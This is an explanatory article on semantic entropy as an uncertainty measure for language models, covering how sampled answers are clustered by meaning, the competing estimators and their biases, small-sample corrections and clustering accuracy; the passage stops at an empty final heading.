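# Semantic entropy as an uncertainty measure for language models and as a check on behavioural tests

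## What does semantic entropy measure?

Semantic entropy measures how much a language model's answers differ in meaning when it is given the same prompt repeatedly. The value is close to zero when nearly all the answers mean the same thing, even if their wording differs, and high when they are spread across several incompatible claims. Researchers at the University of Oxford introduced the measure in 2023 to flag questions that a model would probably get wrong, including questions for which nobody has the right answer available.

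### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function with the name softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a toy case with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until it picks a marker that ends the answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities:

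$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $s$ the answer, $s_i$ its $i$-th token and $s_{<i}$ the tokens before that one.

The simplest rule for picking a token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one. It is deterministic, so the same model with the same prompt gives the same text every time. It also hides most of the distribution. In the toy case it yields "all", and it would still do so if that word had a probability of 0.95. The usual alternative is random sampling, which draws each token with the probability the model assigns to it. A random seed (the number that starts the random-number generator) determines the draw, so runs with different seeds can give different answers to the same prompt.

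Temperature affects how often sampling picks a token other than the most likely one, without changing the network. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax, so a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is nearly greedy decoding. At a temperature of 10, the four words in the example have nearly equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27.

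### Shannon entropy

The standard way to put a number on the spread of a distribution comes from the mathematician and engineer Claude Shannon. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, wanted a measure of how uncertain an outcome is when all we have is the probability of each possibility. From three modest requirements he derived

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$. The base of the logarithm fixes the unit. Base 2 gives bits, and the natural logarithm gives natural units, or nats, which most work on semantic entropy uses.

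If a model can answer a question only "yes" or "no" and gives each answer half the time, the entropy is log 2, or 0.69 nats (one bit), the maximum for two outcomes. If it answers "yes" nine times in ten, the entropy falls to 0.33 nats, and if it always answers "yes", the entropy is zero. The maximum rises with the number of outcomes, since $n$ equally likely outcomes have an entropy of log $n$. Entropy also depends on temperature. The four-word distribution above has an entropy of about 1.2 nats at a temperature of 1 and about 0.2 nats at 0.1.

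### From strings to meanings

The formula needs a list of distinct outcomes, and with free text it isn't obvious what should count as distinct. The simplest choice is to treat every different string as a different outcome. Suppose two models are asked for the capital of France. One answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", each a third of the time. The other answers "Paris", "Lyon" and "Rome", also a third of the time each. Entropy over strings is log 3, or 1.10 nats, in both cases, even though the first model always gives the same answer in different words and the second is close to guessing.

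Shannon had left meaning out on purpose. A telephone line has to carry whatever message comes, and what the message means is, in his words, "irrelevant to the engineering problem". For a person who wants to rely on an answer the priorities are nearly the reverse. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, therefore kept Shannon's formula and changed the outcomes that go into it. They add together the probabilities of all answers that share a meaning $c$, and take the entropy of the totals:

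$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

Semantic entropy is thus the entropy of a model's distribution over the meanings of its answers to one prompt. Two answers share a meaning, on the usual test, if each implies the other in the context of the question. The context matters because "Paris" alone states nothing, whereas as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it amounts to the full sentence. On this definition the first model above scores 0 and the second still scores 1.10. (Nobody can list every answer a model might give, so in practice researchers estimate the value from a handful of samples.)

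Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the difference with uneven probabilities. If a model gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, both entropies are 0.94 nats. Replace "Rome" with "It's Paris" and the entropy over strings stays at 0.94, but the two Paris answers now pool their probability at 0.9 and semantic entropy drops to 0.33. One of Shannon's three requirements explains where the rest went. He asked that when a choice splits into two successive choices, the total entropy should be the entropy of the first choice plus the weighted average entropy of the second. An answer splits in just this way, into what to claim and how to word it:

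entropy over strings = semantic entropy + average entropy of the wording within each meaning

In the Paris example, the entropy over strings is 0.943, of which 0.325 is semantic entropy. The other 0.618, nearly two thirds of the total, comes from the choice between "Paris" and "It's Paris". It follows that semantic entropy can never exceed entropy over strings, and that the gap should tend to be widest where a model has many ways of making the same claim, as it does when it answers in full sentences.

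### What the number describes

A semantic entropy value applies only to one model, one prompt and one sampling setting. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) made the method widely known. In its main experiments, the researchers drew ten answers per question from a single model at temperature 1, discarded the least probable tokens at each step using two standard cut-offs, and changed only the random seed between draws. They report that the method was not particularly sensitive to the details of sampling. Kuhn and colleagues had found in 2023 that a temperature of 0.5 worked best, since higher temperatures gave more varied but less accurate answers. Either way, a value is hard to interpret without its temperature, and values from different settings are not comparable.

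Semantic entropy also differs from the confidence a model states when asked for an answer and a percentage. It is calculated from the model's repeated answers, without asking the model how confident it is. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts methods that rely on stated confidence in a separate class and warns that models tend to be overconfident in their answers. The two measures can disagree, as Farquhar and colleagues found with short biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 little-known people. Of 150 factual claims in the biographies, 45 were false, and semantic entropy identified the false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The test used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the result is weak evidence about how well current models report their own confidence, but the distinction between the two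 measures doesn't depend on it.

Semantic entropy does not measure whether answers are true. A model that has learned a common misconception from its training data may repeat it in every sample, which gives a semantic entropy of about zero. Sebastian Farquhar acknowledged in a University of Oxford press release (2024) that "if an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." High semantic entropy is a reason to doubt the set of answers as a whole, but it does not show which ones are wrong, and one of them may well be right.

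### Confabulation

Semantic entropy is meant to detect one kind of false output, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulation. A confabulated answer is both wrong and arbitrary, in that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. The term is narrower than "hallucination", which people use for almost any false output from a language model. In Farquhar and colleagues' example, a model is asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes names the protein variant KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not.

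They distinguish confabulation from three other causes of false answers: errors learned from bad training data, falsehoods that a model produces because training rewarded them, and systematic failures of reasoning. All of these can look the same in a single answer, so *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from OATML, the Oxford research group behind the work, recommends the simple check of asking the same question again with a different seed. A confabulating model gives a different answer, while a model with a systematic fault usually repeats the same wrong one, which semantic entropy misses. Later technical work uses the word in roughly the same sense. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, for instance, applies it to cases where a model lacks the knowledge to answer but answers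 anyway, with results that are arbitrary or contradict each other from one sample to the next.

Researchers usually measure how well semantic entropy detects wrong answers with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scoring gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, an AUROC of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of flagged answers are wrong, and it doesn't provide a threshold above which to distrust an answer.

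Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of openly available models, at sizes up to 30 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, ten sampled answers had an average of 1.89 distinct meanings when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83. On CoQA, where the model answers from a given passage, the averages were 1.27 for right answers and 1.77 for wrong ones, and the AUROC was 0.77. OATML later reported that subtle bugs had made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been.

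The *Nature* paper extended the work to newer models (LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral), to sentence-length answers, and to mathematics and biology as well as trivia. It also added discrete semantic entropy, a variant that needs only the share of answers in each meaning group and no token probabilities, which allowed the researchers to study GPT-4. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for an entropy that ignores shared meaning. This gap of about 0.1 is the best direct evidence from this early work that counting meanings helps. Farquhar and colleagues regard the 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations specifically, because the scoring covered every wrong answer, including consistent mistakes that the method cannot detect. All of these models are several generations old, so the numbers are not a guide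 to present systems.

### From one prompt to many

Much of what people know about language models comes from behavioural tests, in which a tester submits prompts and scores the text that comes back. These tests are black-box, meaning that they use only the returned text. White-box methods also use token probabilities or activations inside the network, though authors disagree over whether using token probabilities alone makes a method white-box.

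Prompt variation is any change to a prompt's wording, format or order that should not change the right answer, such as replacing "What is the capital of France?" with "Name France's capital". If the model's answer changes anyway, the test result depended partly on the tester's somewhat accidental choice of phrasing.

There is some reason to hope that semantic entropy, which measures the spread of a model's answers to one prompt, could indicate whether the model's behaviour would change if the prompt were reworded. Farquhar and colleagues define an arbitrary answer as one that is sensitive to irrelevant details. They give the random seed as an example, and the exact wording of a question is another such detail. But they varied only the seed. They describe semantic entropy as a kind of consistency check for random seeds, and mention rephrasing the question only as a possible extension. (Xia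 and colleagues depict the method as also sampling answers to paraphrased prompts, but neither Oxford paper computes it that way.) Using semantic entropy to predict sensitivity to wording therefore needs separate evidence.

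## How is semantic entropy calculated from sampled answers?

Researchers estimate semantic entropy by sampling several answers to the same prompt, grouping those that mean the same thing, and computing the entropy over the groups.

In an invented example, someone asks a model "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times and gets ten different strings. The answer is Canberra in six of them, with different wordings (such as "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "Australia's capital is Canberra"), Sydney in three, and Melbourne in one.

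### Sampling the answers

The number of answers, M, is usually ten. Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 with three of their OPT models on CoQA and found no significant improvement beyond ten. Each extra answer requires another full run of the model, which is a reason to use fewer. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues describe "5 or so" as plenty. Five is also the default in *Semantic Entropy*, a demonstration of a software library from the American healthcare company CVS Health.

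Answers are usually sampled at a temperature of 1. Near zero, every draw returns almost the same text, so the entropy is close to zero however the model spreads its probability. At 1, the draws follow the model's probabilities, so the share of answers with a given meaning directly estimates that meaning's probability. Much higher temperatures make the answers worse. When Kuhn and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.5 on CoQA, many answers became nonsensical combinations of words from the passage. They checked 100 of the resulting same-meaning judgements by hand and found only 61% correct.

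The two cut-offs in the *Nature* paper remove unlikely tokens. At each step, the software keeps only the 50 most probable tokens (top-K sampling) and, among those, the smallest set that covers 90% of the probability (nucleus sampling). The answers therefore come from a slightly trimmed version of the model's distribution.

Kuhn and colleagues also found that semantic entropy worked better with plain random sampling than with a variant of beam search, which follows several high-probability continuations in parallel. Beam search looks for the likeliest answers, so it is a poor way to find out what else the model might have answered. Its answers were only about half as diverse, and the AUROC fell from 0.758 to 0.735.

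Farquhar and colleagues draw one extra answer at a temperature of 0.1 to estimate the model's best attempt. They grade this answer as right or wrong and leave it out of the entropy calculation. They prompt the model to answer in a single brief but complete sentence, which keeps most answers to one claim and makes them easier to compare.

### Grouping answers by meaning

A second model tests whether two answers imply each other, a relation called bidirectional entailment. Answers that pass the test form a semantic cluster. Kuhn and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa-large, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, trained on sentence pairs labelled for whether one implies the other. The classifier receives a single text containing the question with one answer, a separator, and the question again with the other answer. It labels the pair "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction".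 The software then swaps the two answers and runs the classifier again, treating them as equivalent only if the label is "entailment" both times.

For their sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues replaced this classifier with GPT-3.5. They gave it the question and the two answers, and asked whether the first answer semantically entails the second, with one of the same three labels as the response. They chose GPT-3.5 because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters.

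The clustering procedure itself is short:

1. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own.
2. Take the next answer and compare it, in both directions, with the first member of each existing cluster in turn.
3. As soon as a comparison gives entailment both ways, add the answer to that cluster and stop comparing.
4. If no cluster matches, start a new one with this answer.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no answers are left.

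The procedure is greedy, meaning that it never revises an earlier assignment. Comparing a new answer with one member of each cluster is enough if sameness of meaning is transitive, because an answer that matches one member then matches them all. Real classifiers are only approximately transitive. Farquhar and colleagues' blog post reports that, for the question of what encephalitis inflames, the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer. Suppose it also treated "central nervous system" and "brain and spinal cord" as equivalent, but not "brain" and "brain and spinal cord". The three answers would form one cluster if "central nervous system" came first, but two if "brain" came first. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on order but found no noticeable problem when they inspected the outputs.

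They also checked the classifier against 300 generations labelled by hand for sameness of meaning, and it was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. (Their appendix gives 95.3% for CoQA and describes the check as 300 samples from each dataset.) These results are reassuring for short answers to factual questions, but I wouldn't extend them to specialist text. *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy* reports that semantic clustering succeeded for only 30% of 1,670 questions from a British professional examination in obstetrics and gynaecology.

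Merging different answers, as with "brain" and "central nervous system", makes semantic entropy too low, and splitting equivalent answers makes it too high. It isn't always clear whether answers are equivalent. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers give the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and others only as 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the answers fail the test and the model looks uncertain, even though the answers agree for most purposes. Differences in format don't necessarily split answers. In an older demonstration by CVS Health, "19", "19 pounds" and "Nineteen pounds" ended up in the same group, with an entropy of zero.

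Hedging can also put answers that otherwise agree into different clusters. In *Detecting LLM confabulations with semantic entropy*, the chemist Joshua Schrier (2024) rebuilt the method with GPT-4o as both the answering model and the judge, and asked who makes the best pizza on Arthur Avenue in the Bronx. The ten answers fell into nine clusters, although three named the same pizzeria. One of those three got its own cluster; it opened with "opinions vary". Schrier reports an entropy of 0.94 in base-10 logarithms, or 2.16 nats. Grouping the answers only by the restaurants they name would give seven clusters and 1.83 nats.

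### From clusters to entropy

The simplest way to finish the calculation is to count. If $n_i$ of the M answers are in cluster $C_i$, the estimated probability of that meaning is $n_i/M$, and the entropy of these shares is discrete semantic entropy:

$$DSE(x) = -\sum_i \frac{n_i}{M} \log \frac{n_i}{M}$$

The Australian example has clusters of 6, 3 and 1, so

$$DSE = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 = 0.90 \text{ nats.}$$

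Counting each of the ten different strings as its own outcome would give an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Of that, 1.40 nats come from differences in wording within the Canberra and Sydney clusters. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) identifies the discrete variant as a plug-in estimator, which uses observed frequencies in place of the unknown probabilities. Such estimates tend to be too low in small samples, because meanings that don't appear in the sample get no weight.

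The main estimator in the *Nature* paper also uses token probabilities. In logarithms, the product that gives an answer's probability becomes a sum:

$$\log P(s \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

This product shrinks with length. An answer of four tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of 0.66, and an answer of twelve such tokens has 0.28, though the model was equally sure of itself at every step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore apply length normalisation, which replaces the sum by the mean:

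$$\log \tilde{p}(s \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Both answers now score 0.9. The correction assumes that longer answers are not inherently more uncertain, which is sometimes false. Kuhn and colleagues found that it made a large difference on CoQA and none on TriviaQA, where the reference answers are mostly single words or short phrases. According to both Oxford papers, the correction has little theoretical justification, but *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) still uses the 2024 estimator with length normalisation.

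A cluster's score is the sum of the scores of its answers. Length-normalised scores are not true probabilities and their total can exceed one, so the last step before the entropy is to divide by the total over all clusters:

$$\hat{P}(C_i \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} \tilde{p}(s \mid x)}{\sum_j \sum_{s \in C_j} \tilde{p}(s \mid x)}, \qquad \widehat{SE}(x) = -\sum_i \hat{P}(C_i \mid x) \log \hat{P}(C_i \mid x)$$

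In the example, suppose the six Canberra answers have length-normalised probabilities of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.50, the three Sydney answers have 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20, and the Melbourne answer has 0.20.

| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 6 | 3 | 1 | |
| Share of answers | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Sum of probabilities | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
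| Share of probability | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.60 |

The weighted value is a third lower than the discrete one because the model gave higher probabilities to the answers in the largest cluster. With other probabilities, it could be higher. For the same ten answers in the same three clusters, sums of 1.6, 1.6 and 0.8 would give shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and an entropy of 1.05 nats.

### The 2023 and 2024 estimators

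The 2023 paper defined semantic entropy in the same way but estimated it differently:

$$\widehat{SE}_{2023}(x) = -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i=1}^{|C|} \log p(C_i \mid x)$$

Here $|C|$ is the number of clusters. The formula averages over clusters without weighting them, so a rare meaning counts as much as a common one. The 2024 version weights each cluster by its probability and adds a step that rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The difference can be large. With the rescaled shares from the table (0.80, 0.16 and 0.04), the 2023 formula gives 1.76 nats, which exceeds the maximum entropy for three outcomes, ln 3 or 1.10 nats.

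Kuhn and colleagues call their estimator unbiased, but the printed formula averages over clusters. It would be unbiased if it averaged over sampled answers, so that a cluster of six answers counted six times, and if the cluster probabilities were exact. In a later blog post, Farquhar and colleagues write that the old and new estimators should have the same expected value, but the new one gave much better results in practice.

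Software adds further variation. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy*, part of a library of uncertainty measures, follows the 2023 paper by default, except that it averages over answers, which would give 1.01 nats on the shares above. Its "direct" option is meant to weight by probability, but in the June 2026 code the sum has one term for every answer instead of one for every cluster. On simple counts of 6, 3 and 1, it would return 3.15 nats instead of the correct 0.90. Comparing published values therefore requires knowing the formula, temperature and logarithm base used for each.

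The 2024 estimator sums the probabilities of the sampled answers within each cluster. Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, describe this as biased and use frequencies instead. One source of bias is that a probable answer already appears more often in the sample, so weighting it by its probability counts that probability twice.

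A model with only two possible answers, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, has a true entropy of 0.50 nats. Ten draws will typically contain eight of the first answer and two of the second. Adding up the probabilities of all ten draws gives 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 for the first answer and 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 for the second. Their shares of the total are 0.94 and 0.06, which give an entropy of 0.22. Using the answers' frequencies instead gives the correct 0.50. Adding up the probabilities but counting each distinct string only once would also work here, and LM-Polygraph has a setting for this, but it is off by default. Farquhar and colleagues write that the discrete estimate converges to the weighted one as M grows. I think this holds only if each distinct string counts once and there is no length normalisation.

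Farquhar and colleagues found that the discrete variant detected errors about as well as the weighted one. The two can have similar AUROCs even when their values differ, because AUROC depends only on how the questions rank. The values can also be close. CVS Health ran both variants on multiple-choice questions with GPT-4.1-mini, adding the original answer to the ten samples. On one question, seven of the eleven answers were E and four were A, and the discrete value was 0.655 nats against 0.669 for the weighted one. However, the variants have little room to differ on one-letter answers, since wording and length hardly vary.

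### Long answers

The method described so far needs answers that each make one claim. Two biographies of the same person can both be accurate and still fail the entailment test because one covers her family and the other her career. Regenerating the text sentence by sentence doesn't help, because the new sentence may also be about something else. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this is the original problem in another form, since the variation reflects uncertainty about which fact to mention next, not about the facts themselves.

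For the GPT-4 biographies they therefore tested each claim separately. A language model split the biography into individual factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote six questions to which the claim could be the answer, in two batches of three. They instructed the model to avoid yes-or-no questions and not to give away facts from the claim. GPT-4 answered each question three times, in as few words as possible, with the preceding part of the biography in its prompt. The researchers computed discrete semantic entropy for each question, over the three new answers plus the original claim, and averaged the six values to score the claim.

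With four items per question, the entropy can take only five values: 0, 0.56, 0.69, 1.04 or 1.39 nats. Averaging over six questions gives a finer scale. If the original claim were left out, GPT-4 could contradict its own biography with the same answer three times and still score zero.

Two details differ from the short-answer procedure. GPT-4 often declined to answer, so Farquhar and colleagues set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half the answers contained a phrase such as "not available" or "unknown". They also went back to using DeBERTa to compare answers, but loosened the test because DeBERTa missed some true matches. Two answers now matched if at least one implied the other and neither contradicted the other, which they call "non-defeating" entailment.

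The looser test also suits comparisons between full claims and short answers. "She teaches chemistry at Fordham University" implies the short answer "Fordham University", but not the other way round. Schrier ran into this problem when he rebuilt the procedure with the strict test, so he replaced the claim with the short answer that came with each generated question. He then pooled the answers to all six questions before clustering, which put "Fordham University" and "Professor of Chemistry" in different clusters because they were correct answers to different questions. The published procedure avoids this second problem by computing entropy separately for each question. Even so, Farquhar and colleagues name the generated questions as the main source of errors, because some of them don't address the point of the claim.

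### What the method costs

For a short answer, the standard setting takes ten runs of the model, or eleven with the low-temperature answer. The number of comparisons depends on how much the answers agree. The greedy procedure makes nine comparisons if all ten answers mean the same thing and 45 if they all differ in meaning. Each comparison takes two calls to the classifier, so the procedure takes between 18 and 90 calls. In the Australian example, if the answers arrive in the order Canberra, Canberra, Sydney, Canberra, Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne, Canberra, Sydney, Canberra, the procedure makes 12 comparisons, which take 24 calls.

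*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes the computation as heavy and the number of comparisons as quadratic in the number of answers. The growth is quadratic in the worst case, but closer to linear when there are only a few clusters. Comparisons also differ greatly in how much computation they take. Kuhn and colleagues note that one comparison with DeBERTa takes less time than generating a single token with their main model. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, each comparison takes two requests to a large model, though each reply is a single word. In a blog post, Farquhar and colleagues estimate that the whole method takes roughly ten times the computation of a plain answer.

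Long text takes far more computation. Each claim requires two calls to a large model to write the questions and 18 to answer them, plus between 36 and 72 calls to the small entailment classifier. Each one-paragraph biography contained about seven claims, so checking it took around 140 calls to the large model and several hundred to the classifier.

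## How much does the value depend on the number of samples and the clustering method?

Semantic entropy usually comes out too low with ten samples or fewer, because rare meanings often don't appear in the sample. Clustering errors can raise or lower the value, and on longer answers they tend to raise it.

### Meanings that never appear in the sample

A model that gives one answer with probability 0.95 and a different one with probability 0.05 has a true semantic entropy of 0.20 nats. Ten samples miss the rarer answer 60% of the time (0.95^10), and the estimate is then zero. In another 32% of cases the rarer answer appears once. Its share is then 0.1, twice its real probability, and the estimate of 0.33 is too high. Averaged over all possible sets of ten samples, the estimate is 0.15, about a quarter too low.

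The absolute shortfall is larger when there are many rare meanings. If one meaning has probability 0.5 and ten others have 0.05 each, ten draws miss six of the rare meanings on average, and the average estimate is 1.33 nats against a true value of 1.84. Ten answers can also form at most ten clusters, so the estimate can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats, however many meanings the model could produce.

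*Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 175 programming problems at a temperature of 1, grouping equivalent programs together. The model and problems stayed the same, but average semantic entropy rose from 1.22 with five samples per problem to 2.23 with thirty, and only then began to level off.

Token probabilities could in principle reveal how much is missing, since they show how much probability the sampled answers account for. The usual estimator discards this information when it rescales the cluster probabilities to sum to one. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, illustrate the loss with a question about whose coronation a march by William Walton was written for. In one scenario the sampled answers have a total probability of 0.8, and in the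 other only 0.4. After rescaling, the largest cluster has a share of 0.625 and the other three have 0.125 each in both scenarios, so semantic entropy is identical. (Their table gives it as 2, but the formula they cite gives 1.55 bits.)

Their alternative leaves the probabilities as they are and spreads the missing part evenly over all the possible meanings, including one for "any other answer". The two scenarios then score 1.83 and 2.20 bits. They report that, with five samples per question, this beat seven other measures over 40 combinations of model and dataset, using Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral. They tested it only on very short answers, and it probably wouldn't work for full sentences. The missing probability includes unseen paraphrases of answers already in the sample, and a sentence has so many possible wordings that nearly all its probability would be missing.

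### Correcting the estimate

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues borrowed their solution in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. It starts from $f_1$, the number of meanings that appear exactly once among $n$ answers. Many one-off meanings suggest that others remain unseen. The Good–Turing formula turns this into an estimate of coverage, and the Chao–Shen formula uses the coverage to adjust the entropy:

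$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}, \qquad \hat{H} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\hat{C}\hat{p}_i \log(\hat{C}\hat{p}_i)}{1-(1-\hat{C}\hat{p}_i)^n}$$

Here $k$ is the number of clusters in the sample and $\hat{p}_i$ is the share of answers in cluster $i$. Multiplying by $\hat{C}$ shrinks the observed shares to leave some probability for unseen meanings. The denominator is the chance that a meaning of that probability would appear at least once in $n$ draws. Dividing by it gives extra weight to the rare meanings that did appear, to make up for equally rare ones that didn't.

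For the ten answers about Australia's capital (six for Canberra, three for Sydney, one for Melbourne), coverage is 0.9. The shares shrink to 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09, and the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.06 nats, with most of the increase coming from Melbourne.

If all ten answers differ in meaning, estimated coverage is zero and the formula can't be used. McCabe and colleagues therefore also estimate the number of meanings from a graph of how strongly the answers imply one another. They use this second estimate when all the answers differ in meaning, and the larger of the two estimates otherwise.

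They tested the correction on five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and on four question-answering datasets. The true semantic entropy is unknown, so they used the value from 100 samples in its place. The uncorrected estimate from ten samples was too low on average, and using token probabilities left it too low by about the same amount. The correction reduced the mean squared error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, by roughly a third to two thirds. The errors were largest on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that can have several right answers, where they fell from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83. The real shortfall may be somewhat larger, since 100 samples can also miss rare meanings.

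A correction that improves the average can still give a poor value for a single question. In the two-answer example above, the Chao–Shen formula gives an average of 0.21 nats, close to the true 0.20. But it gives zero whenever the rare answer is missing, because a sample with no one-off meanings gets no correction, and 0.53 when the rare answer appears once. In McCabe and colleagues' tests of Gemma 3, a very rare second meaning appeared within the first ten draws on three questions, and the corrected value was about ten times too high.

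To see whether the correction helps detect wrong answers, they ranked eleven uncertainty measures by AUROC. The corrected entropy came fourth or fifth, and ordinary semantic entropy, discrete or weighted, came between seventh and eleventh. The estimated number of meanings, which requires no entropy calculation, did at least as well as the corrected entropy. More surprisingly, an entropy over strings that ignores shared meaning came third or fourth, ahead of ordinary semantic entropy. This is hard to reconcile with the *Nature* paper, where grouping answers by meaning raised the average AUROC by about 0.1.

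*Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) refined the correction by changing the coverage formula and the way it is combined with the graph. With five samples, the average error in the estimated number of meanings, measured against the number found in 100 samples, was 2.86, compared with 4.18 for a simple count of the clusters. Mean AUROC with five samples was 0.694, compared with 0.671 for uncorrected entropy, although the method without its last small-sample adjustment already reached 0.693. With ten samples, uncorrected entropy did better, at 0.705 compared with 0.694.

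AUROC depends only on how the values are ranked, so a bias that lowers every value without changing their order does not affect it, but a correction that depends on one or two stray answers can change the order. The differences are too small to settle much. Pan and colleagues also report different AUROCs for discrete semantic entropy and uncorrected entropy, though by their own definition these are the same measure.

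*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* presents a Bayesian estimator, developed at Spotify, that draws more answers for harder questions and fewer for easier ones. The researchers report that it matched the AUROC of the 2024 method with 59% of the samples.

### How well the clusters match human judgement

All these corrections take the clusters as given. McCabe and colleagues compared four clustering methods with a human annotator's groupings. They had GPT-4 Turbo generate questions with more than one right answer (their prompt gave "Name a continent on Earth" as an example), kept 131 after a human check, and collected 100 answers to each from GPT-4o-mini. The methods were a DeBERTa entailment classifier, GPT-4o-mini prompted to judge entailment, and two algorithms that group answers by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The table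 gives the share of answer pairs on which each method agreed with the annotator.

| Clustering method | Questions with several meanings among the answers | Questions with only one |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier (DeBERTa) | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Prompted model (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Embeddings, DBSCAN, well-chosen threshold | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Embeddings, DBSCAN, loose threshold | 0.66 | 0.76 |
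| Embeddings, HDBSCAN | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The small classifier did about as well as the prompted model, and embeddings came close only with the right threshold. Even the better methods make enough mistakes to affect the entropy. When all the answers mean the same thing, the correct entropy is zero and every disagreement is a wrongly split pair. An agreement of 0.80 could then come from splitting 100 equivalent answers into groups of 89 and 11, which gives an entropy of 0.35 nats. Most of the answers were only a few words long, and one person labelled them, so these results are weak evidence about longer text.

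Strict entailment often separates answers that differ only in detail, as with the launch date given as 1 October 1998 or just 1998. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (Grewal, Bonilla and Bui, 2024) gives several pairs that DeBERTa does not class as equivalent. In one pair, the first answer is that mitochondria produce energy for the cells, and the second is that they provide energy to cells "in the body". Another pair describes mammals as warm-blooded animals with hair, but is separated because one answer adds "like humans and dogs". If a model gives each version half the time, semantic entropy is 0.69 nats, the same as if it split evenly between two contradictory answers.

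In other cases the missing detail matters. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues give a coronation question whose answers include "queen elizabeth" and "queen elizabeth ii". The longer name implies the shorter one, but the shorter one could also mean Elizabeth I. The researchers keep the two clusters separate but record that one contains the other. A yes-or-no test of equivalence cannot record that relation.

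### Why longer answers raise the cluster count

Each extra detail in an answer is another chance for the entailment test to fail. Suppose a model always makes the same correct central claim but independently includes each of three true details half the time. That gives eight equally likely versions, and no two imply each other in both directions. Their entropy is ln 8, or 2.08 nats, although the model never contradicts itself. Ten unrelated answers would score 2.30, so the score for varying detail is close to the score for guessing.

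Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, argue that this problem has worsened as newer models write longer one-sentence answers. Once nearly every answer has its own cluster, semantic entropy is close to its maximum for every question, and the only useful information left is how far apart the clusters are. Semantic entropy ignores both that distance and how much the answers within a cluster vary. Asking for brief answers reduces the problem, but the score then describes those answers, not the ones a user would normally see.

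### Measures that grade similarity

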